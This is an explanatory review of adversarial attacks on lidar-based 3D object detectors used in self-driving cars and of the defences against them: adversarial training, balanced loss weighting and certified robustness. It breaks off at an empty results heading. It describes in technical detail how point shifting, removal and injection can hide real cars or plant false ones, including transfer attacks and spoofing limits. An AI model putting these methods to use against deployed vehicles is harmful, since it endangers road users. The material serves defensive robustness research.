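# Adversarial training and certified robustness for lidar object detectors

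## How does a lidar detector work, and what would make it robust?

Lidar measures distance with laser pulses. Many self-driving cars carry lidar sensors, and a program called an object detector turns the measurements into a list of nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians, with a position and size for each. Modern detectors are neural networks, and an attacker can make small changes to the input that cause them to miss a car or report one where the road is clear.

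Researchers have tried to defend detectors by training the network on attacked data, which is called adversarial training, or by cleaning the input before the network receives it. They also build systems for which they can prove that no change to the input within a stated limit will alter the output. Such a proof is called a certificate, and a system that has one is called certifiably robust.

### From laser pulse to scored box

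A lidar fires pulses in a known pattern of directions and times the echoes. Each echo gives a range r. Together with the horizontal angle a and the vertical angle i of the pulse, it fixes one point in space:

x = r cos i cos a, y = r cos i sin a, z = r sin i

The sensor also records how strong the echo was, which depends partly on how reflective the surface is. One pass over the scene is called a sweep, and the points it returns, often each with its echo strength, form a point cloud.

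Most of the point clouds in this field come from three public datasets. KITTI, from 2012, has 7,481 training and 7,518 test clouds from a single 64-beam lidar, with labels for objects in the car camera's view. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset of the same name, which has 1,000 20-second scenes from Boston and Singapore, recorded with a 32-beam lidar that turns 20 times a second. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Waymo Open Dataset, which has 1,150 20-second scenes from three American cities, recorded with five lidars at once. Sun and colleagues count an average of about 120,000 points per frame in KITTI, 34,000 in nuScenes and 177,000 in Waymo.

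Those points are spread very unevenly, because the beams fan out at fixed angles and few of them hit a distant object. In the nuScenes dataset, an object 3 metres away can have up to 12,000 points, while one 80 metres away has at most 100.

A point cloud is an unordered set, mostly surrounded by empty space, and standard image networks expect a full grid. Detectors differ mainly in how they bridge that gap. Lang, Vora and colleagues (2018), in *PointPillars*, divide the ground into squares 16 cm wide and treat the column above each square as one cell, a pillar. Around 97% of the pillars are empty, which leaves 6,000 to 9,000 with points in them. The network then works in these steps:

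1. It describes each point by nine numbers: the three coordinates, the brightness, the offset from the average of the points in the same pillar, and the offset from the pillar's centre.
2. A small learned layer turns the nine numbers into 64 features. For each feature the network keeps only the largest value among the pillar's points.
3. It lays the results back on the ground plan, which gives something like an image seen from above, with 64 channels in place of three colours.
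4. An ordinary image network processes this picture at several resolutions.
5. At each location the last stage starts from template boxes (for cars, 3.9 m long, 1.6 m wide and 1.5 m high, in two orientations). For each template it outputs a confidence score and corrections to position, size and heading.
6. Many templates settle on the same car, so a final filter keeps the box with the highest score and deletes others that overlap it too much. This is non-maximum suppression.

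Step 2 matters to an attacker because the network keeps only the maximum value of each feature, so a single well-placed point can set that value for its whole pillar.

Voxel detectors also divide the vertical direction into cells. *VoxelNet* (Zhou and Tuzel, 2017) used voxels 20 by 20 cm across and 40 cm high, which makes a grid of about 1.4 million voxels, more than 90% of them empty. The later stages resemble those of the pillar detector, with 3D convolutions added to combine neighbouring voxels. These convolutions were slow. VoxelNet processed 4.4 point clouds a second, compared with 62 for PointPillars. Later designs skip the empty voxels.

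Point-based detectors don't use a grid. In *PointRCNN* (Shi, Wang and Li, 2018), the network first marks every point as part of an object or part of the background. Each object point then proposes a box, and a second stage refines the best hundred proposals using the points in and just around them. This keeps exact positions, which a grid blurs, but searching for each point's neighbours takes a lot of computation. *PointLAM* (2026), which proposes a point-based detector that needs less computation, describes voxel methods as a mainstream approach. Hybrids of point-based and voxel methods also exist. These advances do not seem to have made detectors much safer. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, found recent detectors as vulnerable to attack as their predecessors.

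### Scoring a detector

Most benchmarks judge whether a reported box is right by its intersection over union (IoU) with the human-drawn box, which is the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. If the detector places its box for the 3.9 × 1.6 × 1.5 m car, which has a volume of 9.36 m³, half a metre too far forward, the boxes share 3.4 × 1.6 × 1.5 = 8.16 m³ and together cover 10.56 m³, so the IoU is 0.77. If the box is instead 30 cm too far to one side, the IoU is 0.68.

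That difference determines whether a box counts as a correct detection. KITTI's rules, in *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, require an overlap of 70% for cars and 50% for pedestrians and cyclists, and Sun and colleagues use the same thresholds for vehicles and pedestrians. The box 30 cm off to the side therefore counts as a false positive, and the car counts as missed.

nuScenes has a different rule. It matches boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground, at thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, because a small error on something as narrow as a pedestrian can bring the IoU to zero. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) adds that sparse lidar data often cannot support an exact estimate of an object's extent. An attack that merely distorts boxes will look worse under KITTI's rule than under this one.

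Detectors are usually scored by mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of reports that are right, and recall is the share of real objects found. Suppose a test set contains four cars and the detector reports five. In order of confidence, the reports are right, right, wrong, right, wrong, and the detector misses the fourth car. After the first two reports, recall is 0.5 and precision is 1. After four reports, both are 0.75, and recall rises no further. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, which here is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69. The mAP is the mean of this score across classes, so if pedestrians score 0.51 and cyclists 0.60, the mAP is 0.60.

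If an attacker hides one of the two cars the detector scored highest, average precision for cars falls from 0.69 to 0.42. If the attacker instead plants a false car that gets the top score, average precision falls to 0.48. Papers on robustness often report the mAP ratio, which is mAP under attack divided by mAP on clean data. For cars alone, the ratio would be 61% in the first case and 70% in the second. The ratio makes detectors of different quality comparable, but it doesn't show whether the attack hid real cars or added false ones. This difference matters in traffic because a missed car may lead to a collision, while a false one may cause the vehicle to brake hard on an open road.

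### What an attacker can change, and how much

An attacker can shift points, remove them or add them. Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, call these perturbation, detachment and attachment, and use gradients to choose the changes. A gradient measures how much the detector's error would grow or shrink if a point moved slightly. To shift points, the attack moves all of them step by step in the direction that should raise the error. To remove points, it ranks them by the size of their gradient and deletes the most influential in ten rounds, recalculating each time. To add points, it places new ones where the most influential points already are and then moves them. Ordinary conditions cause milder versions of all three. Range errors shift points, dark surfaces remove them by absorbing too much light to return a detectable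 echo, and other cars' lidars add stray ones.

Any of the three can produce either harm. For camera images, *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) lists the outcomes as vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling. Mislabelling, such as calling a cyclist a car, is milder than the other two, since the detector still reports that something is there.

Robustness is only meaningful against a limited attacker, because one who can rewrite the whole point cloud can produce any scene. Researchers use two kinds of limit.

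One way to limit an attack is to cap how far each point may move while letting every point move. Zhang and colleagues set the cap at values from 0.5 to 10 cm. All 120,000 or so points in a KITTI cloud might therefore be wrong, each by at most 10 cm.

The other caps how many points may change and lets those few change arbitrarily. Zhang and colleagues removed between 0.1% and 2% of the points, which for an average KITTI cloud means roughly 120 to 2,400, and in separate tests added 164 points on KITTI and 500 on Waymo (with a further cap on how far the added points could drift from where they started). Liu, Jia and Gong (2021), in *PointGuard*, give a pure version of the count. For an original cloud T and an attacked cloud T*, the size of the attack is

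max(|T|, |T*|) − |T ∩ T*|

where the bars count points and the last term is the number of points the two clouds have in common. If T has 1,000 points and the attacker moves 10 and adds 5, the size is 1,005 − 990 = 15. It makes no difference whether the 10 points moved a millimetre or across the street.

An attack can stay within a limit on how far points move while exceeding a limit on how many points change, or the reverse. Shifting every point by 1 cm changes all the points but moves each one very little, while moving ten points by 30 metres changes few points but moves them far. A defence proved against one kind of attack may give no protection against the other. Lidar spoofing equipment injects or erases echoes, so it is limited mainly by how many points it can add or remove, and by where the points can land.

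Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they have the network and can compute its gradients. Black-box attackers lack this access, so they must either try inputs and watch the outputs or build the attack on another detector and hope it transfers. In an adaptive attack, the attacker has white-box access, also knows the defence, and designs the attack to get around it. If a filter deletes isolated points, for instance, the attacker looks for harmful points close to real surfaces. Testing a defence only with attacks that ignore it gives little evidence of how well it would work once attackers knew its design.

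### Surviving attacks and holding a certificate

Developers test most defences by running a set of attacks and reporting the accuracy that remains. This measures empirical robustness, and the result is only as reliable as the attacks are strong. A later attacker may use a better method or search for longer. Liu and colleagues note that stronger or adaptive attacks often broke defences for point clouds that had seemed to work.

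A certificate is a proof that the output for one input will stay the same under every change within a given limit, including changes nobody has thought of. What Liu and colleagues call the certified perturbation size is the largest number of altered points for which the proof holds, and it varies from input to input. To summarise a test set, they use certified accuracy, the share of inputs that the system answers correctly and that also have a certificate of at least a given size. Suppose a test set has five point clouds, one answered wrongly and four answered correctly with certified sizes of 3, 12, 20 and 40 points. The certified accuracy is 60% at an attack size of 10 points and 20% at 30.

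Accuracy under the attacks somebody has tried is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst attack, since a stronger attack may exist. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, since an input without a certificate may still be safe. So if a defended system's certified accuracy is higher than an undefended system's accuracy under the attacks tried, the true gap under the worst attack is at least as large as the measured one.

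A certificate proves that a detector's prediction will stay the same within a stated limit, but the prediction can still be wrong. This is why certified accuracy counts only correct predictions. The certificate also guarantees nothing beyond its limit, so a proof that covers 40 altered points doesn't establish what happens with 41.

### Why detectors are harder to defend than classifiers

Much of the theory of robustness was developed for classifiers, which receive one object and return one label. Certifying a classifier means showing that its top label stays ahead of the runner-up under any allowed change to the input. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), which studied camera images, points out that a detector instead returns a list of boxes with no fixed length or order. A slight change to the input may move the third box to second place or add a sixth, so even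 defining "the same output" takes some work. The box coordinates are also continuous, and many defences built for labels do not carry over to them. Detectors also take far more compute to train than classifiers, which makes adversarial training computationally demanding.

In the filtering step, whether a box is kept depends on the scores of the boxes it overlaps. If an attacker raises the score of a badly placed box above that of a good box it overlaps, non-maximum suppression keeps the bad box and deletes the good one, even though the network had found the car. Lébé and colleagues write that guarantees are difficult for object detection because of this filter, IoU matching and coordinate prediction. As of July 2026, they describe certified defences for object detection as still at an early stage.

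A classifier is always given an object, but most of the places a detector checks are empty. Shi and colleagues mention an earlier detector that spread 80,000 to 100,000 template boxes through the scene, while an average labelled nuScenes frame holds about 27 vehicles and pedestrians. The two figures come from different systems, but the proportion is typical. Nearly every template should produce no detection, and an attacker who wants a false car needs only one of them to produce one. A proof that no false car can appear must therefore cover every place where a box could go, whereas a proof that a particular real car cannot vanish concerns only one place.

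Because points are spread unevenly, a limit on how many an attacker can change is also misleading. Removing 2% of an average KITTI cloud takes away about 2,400 points. A car 80 metres away may return fewer than 100, and Waymo's labels include objects with five points or fewer. An attacker allowed to remove 2,400 points can delete every point on such an object, leaving the detector with only the gap in the background as evidence. The number of points an object returns therefore puts a practical limit on any guarantee that the detector will still find it after points are removed.

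## How fragile are undefended detectors, and can the measurements be trusted?

To judge what a defence adds, we need to know how badly the same detector does without it. Zhang and colleagues give the broadest set of figures, from attacks on eight detectors on KITTI and Waymo. SECOND, Voxel-RCNN, Part-A² and PDV divide space into voxels, while PointPillar (also called PointPillars) uses pillars. PointRCNN and 3DSSD work on the points directly, and PV-RCNN combines points with voxels.

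### Shifts of a few centimetres

Their strongest shifting attack on average is projected gradient descent (PGD). It moves every point a little at random, then follows the gradient for 40 steps and pulls back any point that goes past the limit. With a limit of 10 cm, the step size is about 3 mm.

At that limit, PointPillar's mAP on KITTI fell from 67.22 to 4.90, or 7.28% of its clean score. PointRCNN kept 14% of its clean score, 3DSSD 19%, and Voxel-RCNN 80.24%. The eight detectors kept 47% on average. Smaller shifts did less harm, but PointPillar still lost almost half its mAP when no point could move more than 3 cm. On Waymo, 10 cm shifts cut its mAP from 57.0 to 2.8.

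The attack's effect depends heavily on the number of steps. On KITTI, PointPillar had an mAP of 40.51 after one large step, about eight times its mAP after 40 small steps. Clean accuracy did not predict robustness. PDV had the best clean score of the eight detectors but kept 62% of it under attack, while the older and simpler SECOND kept 71%.

Zhang and colleagues traced PointPillar's fragility to how the network describes each point. They retrained it with pillar widths from 8 to 20 cm, and it never kept more than 8% of its mAP under 10 cm shifts. A version that received only each point's coordinates and brightness kept 64%. Adding each point's offset from the average of its pillar lowered this to 25%, and adding the offset from the pillar's centre instead lowered it to 12%. The standard network uses both offsets. They are probably more fragile because they are so small. A 10 cm shift barely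 changes a coordinate of 30 metres, but a point in a pillar 16 cm wide is at most 8 cm from the centre in either horizontal direction, so the same shift can exceed the largest possible offset.

*LiDAR-SHIELD* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on two of the detectors with the same limit, number of steps and step size. On KITTI, PointPillars kept 10.59% and SECOND 65.48%. In scenes from the driving simulator CARLA, they kept 3.46% and 73.21%. The gap between the two detectors is therefore reproducible. But this attack also follows the detector's own gradients, which guide attacks on voxel detectors poorly.

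### Why voxels mislead a gradient attack

Most voxel detectors begin by replacing the points in each voxel with their average. If a voxel holds N points p₁ to p_N, with average f, and L is the detector's error, then for every point i

∂L/∂pᵢ = (1/N) · ∂L/∂f

The right-hand side is the same for every point in the voxel, so all the points get the same gradient and move the same way. The attack can shift them as a group but can't move them relative to one another, even though that might do more harm.

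Moving a point can also put it in a different voxel. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, SECOND used voxels 5 cm wide and 10 cm high, so a point that moves 10 cm can cross one or two boundaries. The later layers respond to which voxels are occupied as well as to the values in them, but the gradient describes only the effect of changing values in voxels that stay occupied, not the effect of one voxel emptying and its neighbour filling up.

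Zhang and colleagues tested whether reassigning moved points to voxels changes the effect of an attack on SECOND. Under the 10 cm attack, SECOND kept 98.63% of its mAP when every point stayed assigned to its original voxel, and 93.77% when the moved points were assigned to voxels again, as they would be in a real detector. At 7 cm it scored 103.19%, so the attack slightly improved detection. When they reversed the attack, moving each point in the direction that should be harmless according to the gradient, SECOND kept only 70.80%.

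This result is strange because reversing the gradient should help the detector if the gradient is reliable. It did help when the voxels were 20 cm wide, where SECOND kept 101.78% under the reversed attack and 89.55% under the ordinary one. The reversed attack therefore works only at some voxel sizes. Zhang and colleagues used it for the voxel detectors in their main comparison, so the 80.24% for Voxel-RCNN comes from an attack with no sound way of finding the worst shift. The same doubt applies to any voxel detector tested this way, including one that has had adversarial training.

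### Borrowed attacks as a check

A transfer attack can show whether a white-box test overstates a detector's robustness. The tester computes altered points on a different network with more useful gradients, then feeds them to the detector under test. A white-box attacker could do the same, so if these points do more damage than those computed from the detector's own gradients, the white-box test missed a stronger attack.

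Zhang and colleagues also reused attacks made against the other detectors, models trained on Waymo, and a segmentation network, which labels every point and draws no boxes. The attack made against the segmentation network cut SECOND to 48.09% of its mAP, while the attack made against SECOND itself cut it to 70.80%. A momentum version of the attack, in which each step partly continues in the direction of earlier ones, cut it to 41.92%. The table compares the PGD figures with the lowest figures from any of their 10 cm shifting attacks on KITTI.

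| Detector | mAP kept under PGD on its own gradients | Lowest mAP kept under any shifting attack | Gradients behind the lowest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voxel-RCNN | 80% | 48% | models trained on Waymo |
| Part-A² | 75% | 44% | segmentation network |
| SECOND | 71% | 42% | segmentation network |
| PDV | 62% | 49% | its own, with momentum |
| PV-RCNN | 50% | 38% | segmentation network |
| 3DSSD | 19% | 19% | its own |
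| PointRCNN | 14% | 14% | its own |
| PointPillar | 7% | 7% | its own |

All four voxel detectors end up between 42% and 49%, and Voxel-RCNN no longer leads PDV. All four still do better than the two point-based detectors, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that voxel detectors are generally more robust. That may be right, but the comparison is still uneven because the voxel detectors were tested with substitutes for an attack that works as intended on the point-based detectors.

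Transferred attacks can't replace white-box ones, though. PointPillar kept 80% of its mAP under the segmentation attack, the most of the eight detectors, but it ranked last when the attack used its own gradients.

The figures for removing and adding points have the same weakness. When the attack chose points using each detector's own gradients, removing 2% of the points left the detectors with about 62% of their mAP on average. But when Zhang and colleagues removed points chosen using PDV's gradients, the other seven detectors all did worse. SECOND kept 48% of its mAP instead of 68%, PointRCNN kept 44% instead of 68%, and the average over all eight detectors was 49%. When the attack added 164 points, using PDV's gradients lowered the average from 82% to 70%. PDV also lost the most mAP to both removed and added points when each detector was attacked using its own gradients. Zhang and colleagues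 suggest this may be because PDV uses the number of points in each candidate box to set its confidence.

The adding attack can also get weaker when its points are allowed to move further, which should not happen, because an attacker with a 1-metre limit can do everything that one with a half-metre limit can. SECOND's mAP was 53.6 at the half-metre limit and 60.4 at 1 metre. Gkillas and colleagues, who added 300 points, saw the same effect between 0.5 and 0.7 metres. The explanation in both studies is that the search pushes points out of the sensitive regions, so the higher mAP at the larger limit reflects a failure of the attack.

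Raw gradients are also a crude way to pick the points that matter most. In *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack*, You, Xu and Demetriou (2026) averaged gradients over 25 intermediate positions of each object's points and then over many scenes to make a general map of the regions a detector relies on to detect a car. They then attacked cars 5 to 8 metres away, using the map to choose which one-degree-wide wedges of the sensor's view to alter. Reducing PointPillars' recall on KITTI to zero took the 30 most important wedges, compared with 50 chosen at random.

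### Newer detectors, and the opposite ranking

Chandorkar and colleagues tested four detectors on nuScenes and Waymo in July 2026. The two newer ones are PillarNeSt, a pillar detector, and FocalFormer3D, a voxel detector with a transformer as its last stage. The two older ones are PointPillars and CenterPoint. CenterPoint is a voxel detector that finds objects from peaks in a map of likely object centres.

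The attacks that shift, remove or add points are all designed to lower the square root of the class probability multiplied by the predicted IoU, so they target the box's position as well as its label. The table shows what share of its average precision for cars each detector lost on nuScenes.

| Detector | Adding | Removing | Shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars (pillars) | 85.4% | 25.9% | 10.0% |
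| PillarNeSt (pillars) | 32.2% | 24.6% | 20.2% |
| CenterPoint (voxels) | 3.9% | 15.1% | 65.5% |
| FocalFormer3D (voxels) | 7.8% | 20.6% | 38.9% |

Shifting points hurt the two voxel detectors most, while adding points hurt the two pillar detectors most. Shifting lowered scores for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists by 85.8% for CenterPoint and 81.5% for FocalFormer3D. On Waymo, it lowered their car scores by 91.0% and 88.5%, respectively. A fourth attack, which disturbs the network's internal features, lowered car scores on nuScenes by 8% to 17.5%.

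Most of the damage was missed objects. FocalFormer3D was designed to miss fewer objects, yet it missed many under shifting. Chandorkar and colleagues attribute this to its transformer, which combines information from the whole scene, so disturbed points far from a car can affect how the network represents that car. Objects close to the sensor were also vulnerable to shifting, even though they return far more points than distant ones. When a detector did find an object, it often got the heading wrong, and a planner needs the heading to predict where a car will go.

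### Attacks that use no gradients

Chandorkar and colleagues also ran a black-box attack from *LiDAttack* (2024), which had almost no effect. Losses typically stayed below 2.6%, and on nuScenes cars no detector lost more than 0.3%. The attack keeps a set of candidate changes, scores each by the detector's confidence, and combines and mutates the better ones. It occasionally accepts a worse candidate to keep the search from getting stuck.

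Chandorkar and colleagues found only small losses when they tested one version of one attack on four detectors, which isn't enough to support their conclusion that the detectors are robust to black-box attacks. Gkillas and colleagues ran an attack based on the same method against SECOND on KITTI, placing 20 points within half a metre of the target's box and allowing up to 1,000 queries per target. The mAP fell from 70.43 to 52.51, a loss of about a quarter. The borrowed attacks in Zhang and colleagues' study, which are also black-box, cut several detectors' scores by half.

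Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari (2025), in *Hi-ALPS*, come at the problem from the other side. They argue that when an optimised attack succeeds, nobody can tell whether the detector was weak or the attack unusually good. Their test therefore optimises nothing. It follows a rule of thumb, that the outermost points matter most because they define an object's outline, and applies it in steps to six detectors on KITTI:

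- Level 0 is the unaltered data.
- Level 1 moves random points in random directions.
- Level 2 moves random points towards the centre of the object's box.
- Level 3 moves the outermost points towards the centre.
- Level 4 adds or removes points at random places on the object.
- Level 5 adds or removes points at its outer edge.

Each test altered 25% or 50% of the points on every object the detector had found. Level 1 had little effect. With 50% of the points altered, all six detectors kept about 75% of their mAP at level 2 and less than half at level 5. With 25% altered, the damage did not grow steadily from level to level, so the level number is only a rough guide to severity.

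These changes are large. At level 1, a point may move by at most 1% of the box's diagonal, about 4.5 cm for a typical car. At levels 2 and 3, it may move to the centre of the box, more than 2 metres from a far corner. The step from level 1 to level 2 changes both the distance and the direction, and the drop to 75% may be due more to the distance. The test doesn't use gradients, so it avoids the errors that voxels can introduce into them. It shows that detectors fail under crude damage that leaves the objects recognisable to a person, but it doesn't measure how they would perform under the worst possible damage of the same size.

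Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari found no clear link between a detector's type and its robustness. PointRCNN and PV-RCNN tended to keep the most mAP, but PointRCNN ranked second to last in Zhang and colleagues' shifting test.

### Why the rankings disagree

PointPillars is the only detector that both main studies tested, and both tested it on Waymo. Attacks that shift points reduced its mAP by 95% in Zhang and colleagues' study and its average precision for cars by 9.4% in Chandorkar and colleagues' study. Differences between the attacks are the most likely cause of this gap, since the data and the basic design are the same. The attacks have different objectives, and they may also differ in how far they move the points. The first figure covers all object classes and the two groups trained their networks separately, but neither difference seems big enough to explain the gap.

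Chandorkar and colleagues acknowledge that attacks work better against some detector designs than others, and they chose theirs so that each detector would face at least one suited to it. They say shifting is especially effective against voxel detectors and adding against pillar detectors, and their results follow this pattern. The ranking under any single attack therefore partly reflects their choice of attacks. A stronger shifting attack on PointPillars exists, so that detector's small loss in their test is poor evidence that pillar detectors resist shifting. CenterPoint's loss of 91.0% on Waymo suggests that the 70 to 80% some voxel detectors kept in the earlier study overstates their robustness, although CenterPoint was not among that study's eight detectors.

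The models differ too. CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D don't use template boxes, and Chandorkar and colleagues blame part of their weakness on this. Other factors must also matter, because PillarNeSt has the same kind of last stage as CenterPoint but lost 20.2% under shifting, while CenterPoint lost 65.5%.

The studies also conflict on whether detectors are more robust on denser point clouds. Zhang and colleagues found detectors more robust to shifting on Waymo than on KITTI and attribute this to Waymo's denser point clouds. Their tables show this only for the four voxel detectors and PV-RCNN. PointPillar, PointRCNN and 3DSSD kept slightly less of their mAP on Waymo than on KITTI. The gradient attack is unreliable against the detectors that seemed to gain, and in a denser cloud more points in each voxel share one gradient, so some of the gain may come from a weaker attack. In Chandorkar and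 colleagues' tests, shifting did far more harm to the two voxel detectors on dense Waymo data than on sparse nuScenes data. But Waymo's scoring rule penalizes inaccurate boxes more than nuScenes's does, which could account for part of the difference.

A detector's vulnerability also depends on the attacker's goal. *Adversarial Obstacle Generation Against LiDAR-Based 3D Object Detection* (2024) describes an attack that plants a false car by simulating a sparse obstacle and moving its points along the laser's rays. Voxel-based detectors were more vulnerable to it than point-based ones, the reverse of the ranking Zhang and colleagues found for shifting attacks. With 20 points, the attack had a mean success rate of 89% against PV-RCNN.

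## What does adversarial training gain, and what does it cost?

On KITTI, adversarial training raised PointPillar's mAP under 10 cm shifts from 4.90 to 47.16 and lowered its clean mAP by 2.5 points. Some better-looking results are probably misleading, because the detectors scored higher under attack than on clean data.

### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for network weights that make the average error on the training data small. Adversarial training tries to make the error small on the worst version of each cloud that an attacker could produce:

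min_θ E[ max_{X′ ∈ S(X)} L(f_θ(X′), G) ]

Here f_θ is the detector with weights θ, X is a training cloud, and G is its set of true boxes. S(X) contains every cloud an attacker could make from X within the stated limit, L is the detector's error, and E is the average over the training set. The attacker chooses X′ to raise the error, and training adjusts θ to lower it.

Nobody can check every cloud in S(X), so developers use a quick attack as a stand-in for the inner maximum. Zhang and colleagues trained their eight detectors this way. For shifted points, one training step works as follows:

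1. The detector processes a clean cloud, and the training program measures its error against the true boxes.
2. The program computes the gradient of the error at each point.
3. It moves the points in the direction that should raise the error, each by at most 5 cm.
4. A voxel or pillar detector sorts the moved points into cells again.
5. The detector processes the altered cloud, and the program measures the error against the original boxes. Those boxes are still correct, because the car itself has not moved.
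6. The program adjusts the weights to lower the error.

Zhang and colleagues trained against removed points by deleting 2% of each cloud in step 3, and against added points by inserting 164 points that could move by up to 5 cm.

Every attack step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much work as an ordinary training step. A one-step attack therefore roughly doubles the computation needed for training, and the 40-step attack from the tests would multiply it by about 41. The training used one step to save time. But a one-step attack usually falls short of the maximum loss, so the detector may learn to withstand that attack and still fail against a stronger one. Even training with a long attack would not certify the detector's robustness.

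Random changes to the training data improve robustness much less than adversarial training does. Zhang and colleagues also trained detectors on point clouds with points dropped at random, parts of objects mixed together and noise added. The detectors' average mAP ratio under the 10 cm shifting attack rose only from 47.29% to 47.88%.

### What researchers learned from classifiers

Much of the work on adversarial training for point clouds concerns classifiers, which take less compute to train than detectors. In *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, Liu, Yu and Su (2019) trained PointNet, an early network that classifies an object directly from its points. They used computer-made shapes from 16 easily distinguished classes, with 1,024 points per shape. At every training step, they averaged the error on clean objects and on objects altered by a one-step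 attack.

The attacks targeted only objects that the network had classified correctly. The one-step attack fooled the ordinary network on 39.8% of them and the adversarially trained one on 7.3%. A ten-step attack fooled the ordinary network on 74.2% and the adversarially trained one on 37.1%. Adversarial training resulted in an error rate of 0.5% on clean objects.

Both of those attacks limit the total movement of the cloud, so they can move a few important points a long way. Adversarial training reduced the error rate only from 64.5% to 59.1% against another ten-step attack, which moved every point by the same distance at each step. Liu, Yu and Su concluded that adversarial training does not transfer well to perturbations with a different distribution. This is a severe limitation, because both kinds of attack shift points and differ only in how they spread the movement.

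*3D-ANC* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the same training method against a wider set of attacks. The training raised PointNet's accuracy against attacks that use repeated gradient steps from 1.6% to 15.1%. But it lowered accuracy from 65.0% to 36.3% against attacks that remove points, and from 48.7% to 22.0% against attacks that add them. Averaged over five attacks, the adversarially trained network scored 25.3% and the ordinary one 39.5%. Training against one kind of attack can therefore leave a classifier more vulnerable to others.

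One remedy is to train on several kinds of attack at once. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition*, proposed hybrid training, which divides the samples of each class into equal parts and applies a different attack to each part, such as adding, removing or shifting points. Accuracy rose from 31.40% to 76.26% against an attack that shifts points along the object's surface, and from 54.54% to 73.43% and from 61.26% to 75.45% against two other shifting attacks. The attackers knew neither the network's weights nor the defence, so these figures do not show how well hybrid training would withstand an adaptive attack.

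*PointCAT* (2022) replaced the gradient attack with a second network that learns to produce harmful noise while the classifier learns to resist it. It also added a contrastive loss, which makes the classifier give objects of the same class similar internal features. In *Adversarially Robust 3D Point Cloud Recognition Using Self-Supervisions*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2021) combined adversarial training with self-supervised tasks, which need no human labels because the data provide the answers. One such task is a jigsaw based on rearranged pieces of a point cloud. They found that well-chosen tasks significantly improved robustness, and they attribute this to local features, which limit how far a change to a few points can spread through the network.

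Two more recent methods train without attacked data. Huang and colleagues observed that features of different classes often overlap inside a classifier, so an attacker can easily push an object from one class into another. Their method fixes the last layer of the network so that each class has its own direction, with all directions as far apart as possible. For K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two directions is −1/(K − 1), or about 91.5 degrees for 40 classes. Training then aligns each object's features with the direction of its class.

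Fixing the directions completely caused a small loss on clean data, because some classes had more than ten times as many examples as others. Huang and colleagues therefore let the directions rotate together during training, keeping the angles between them fixed. They also added a loss that pulls each object towards the average of its own class and pushes it away from the nearest average of another class. PointNet's clean accuracy rose from 86.2% to 87.1%, and its average accuracy over five attacks rose from 39.5% to 78.8%. For DGCNN, a network that compares neighbouring points, average accuracy under attack rose from 27.2% to 80.9%, while the best competing defence reached 46.9%.

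On four attacks that preserve an object's shape, the gain for PointNet was smaller, from 24.7% to 63.6%. All of these attacks are older than the defence. An attacker who knew about the fixed directions could try to push features away from them directly, which would be a harder test.

Separating the classes helps only if small changes to the points also cause small changes to the features. Alonso, Li and Li (2026), in *Beyond Defenses*, work on this second condition with a method called manifold-aligned regularization. They give the network extra information about each point, including an estimate of the surface's curvature and descriptions of the shape and point density around it at several scales. During training, the network receives two versions of each object, one of them slightly rotated and jittered. The extra loss is

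D(f(X₁), f(X₂)) / (‖Φ(X₁) − Φ(X₂)‖² + ε)

where D measures how much the network's output changed, Φ contains the extra geometric information, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A given change in output therefore costs more when the underlying geometry has barely changed. Across five network designs, the method raised average accuracy under attack by 20.02 percentage points on ModelNet40, a set of computer-made shapes, and by 8.83 points on ScanObjectNN, which consists of scans of real objects.

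The smaller gain on real scans matters for lidar because lidar data are even worse. Huang and colleagues sampled 2,048 points from each object, while a lidar records only the near side of a car and gets few points from a distant one. Curvature estimates from so few points would be rough. A detector must also predict a box's position and heading, which widely separated class directions do not improve.

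### Balancing the clean and attacked errors

A detector trained on both clean and attacked clouds has two errors to reduce, and if they are simply added, the larger one can dominate. Zhang and colleagues proposed balanced adversarial focal training (BAFT), which weights each error according to the current values of both. The idea comes from focal loss, which gives hard examples more weight during training.

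BAFT first turns the two errors into shares that add up to 1, with the larger share going to the smaller error:

p_clean = e^(−L_clean) / (e^(−L_clean) + e^(−L_adv)), p_adv = 1 − p_clean

It then calculates a raw weight for each error, using a focusing parameter γ and an offset ζ:

v_clean = −(1 − p_clean)^γ · log(p_clean) + ζ

v_adv = −(1 − p_adv)^γ · log(p_adv) + ζ

Finally, it scales the weights so that they add up to 1 and combines the errors:

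w_clean = v_clean / (v_clean + v_adv), w_adv = 1 − w_clean

L_total = w_clean · L_clean + w_adv · L_adv

Suppose the clean error is 1 and the attacked error is 2, with Zhang and colleagues' values of γ = 2 and ζ = 0.5. The shares are 0.73 and 0.27, and the raw weights are 0.52 and 1.20. After scaling, the clean error has a weight of about 0.30 and the attacked error about 0.70, so the weighted total is 1.70.

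Without the offset, the raw weights here would be 0.02 and 0.70, and the clean error would get only 3% of the total weight. The weights depend only on the difference between the errors, so errors of 5 and 6 would get the same weights as errors of 1 and 2. When the errors are equal, each gets half the weight.

Zhang and colleagues compared BAFT with plain addition of the two errors on the voxel detector PDV. Plain addition gave an mAP of 73.59 on clean data and 72.48 under 10 cm shifts, while BAFT gave 74.34 and 76.61. Ordinary adversarial training had the lowest clean score, 71.65, and the highest score under attack, 87.61. Adding the clean error therefore accounted for more than two thirds of BAFT's advantage over ordinary adversarial training on clean data, and the changing weights accounted for the rest.

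### Results on KITTI

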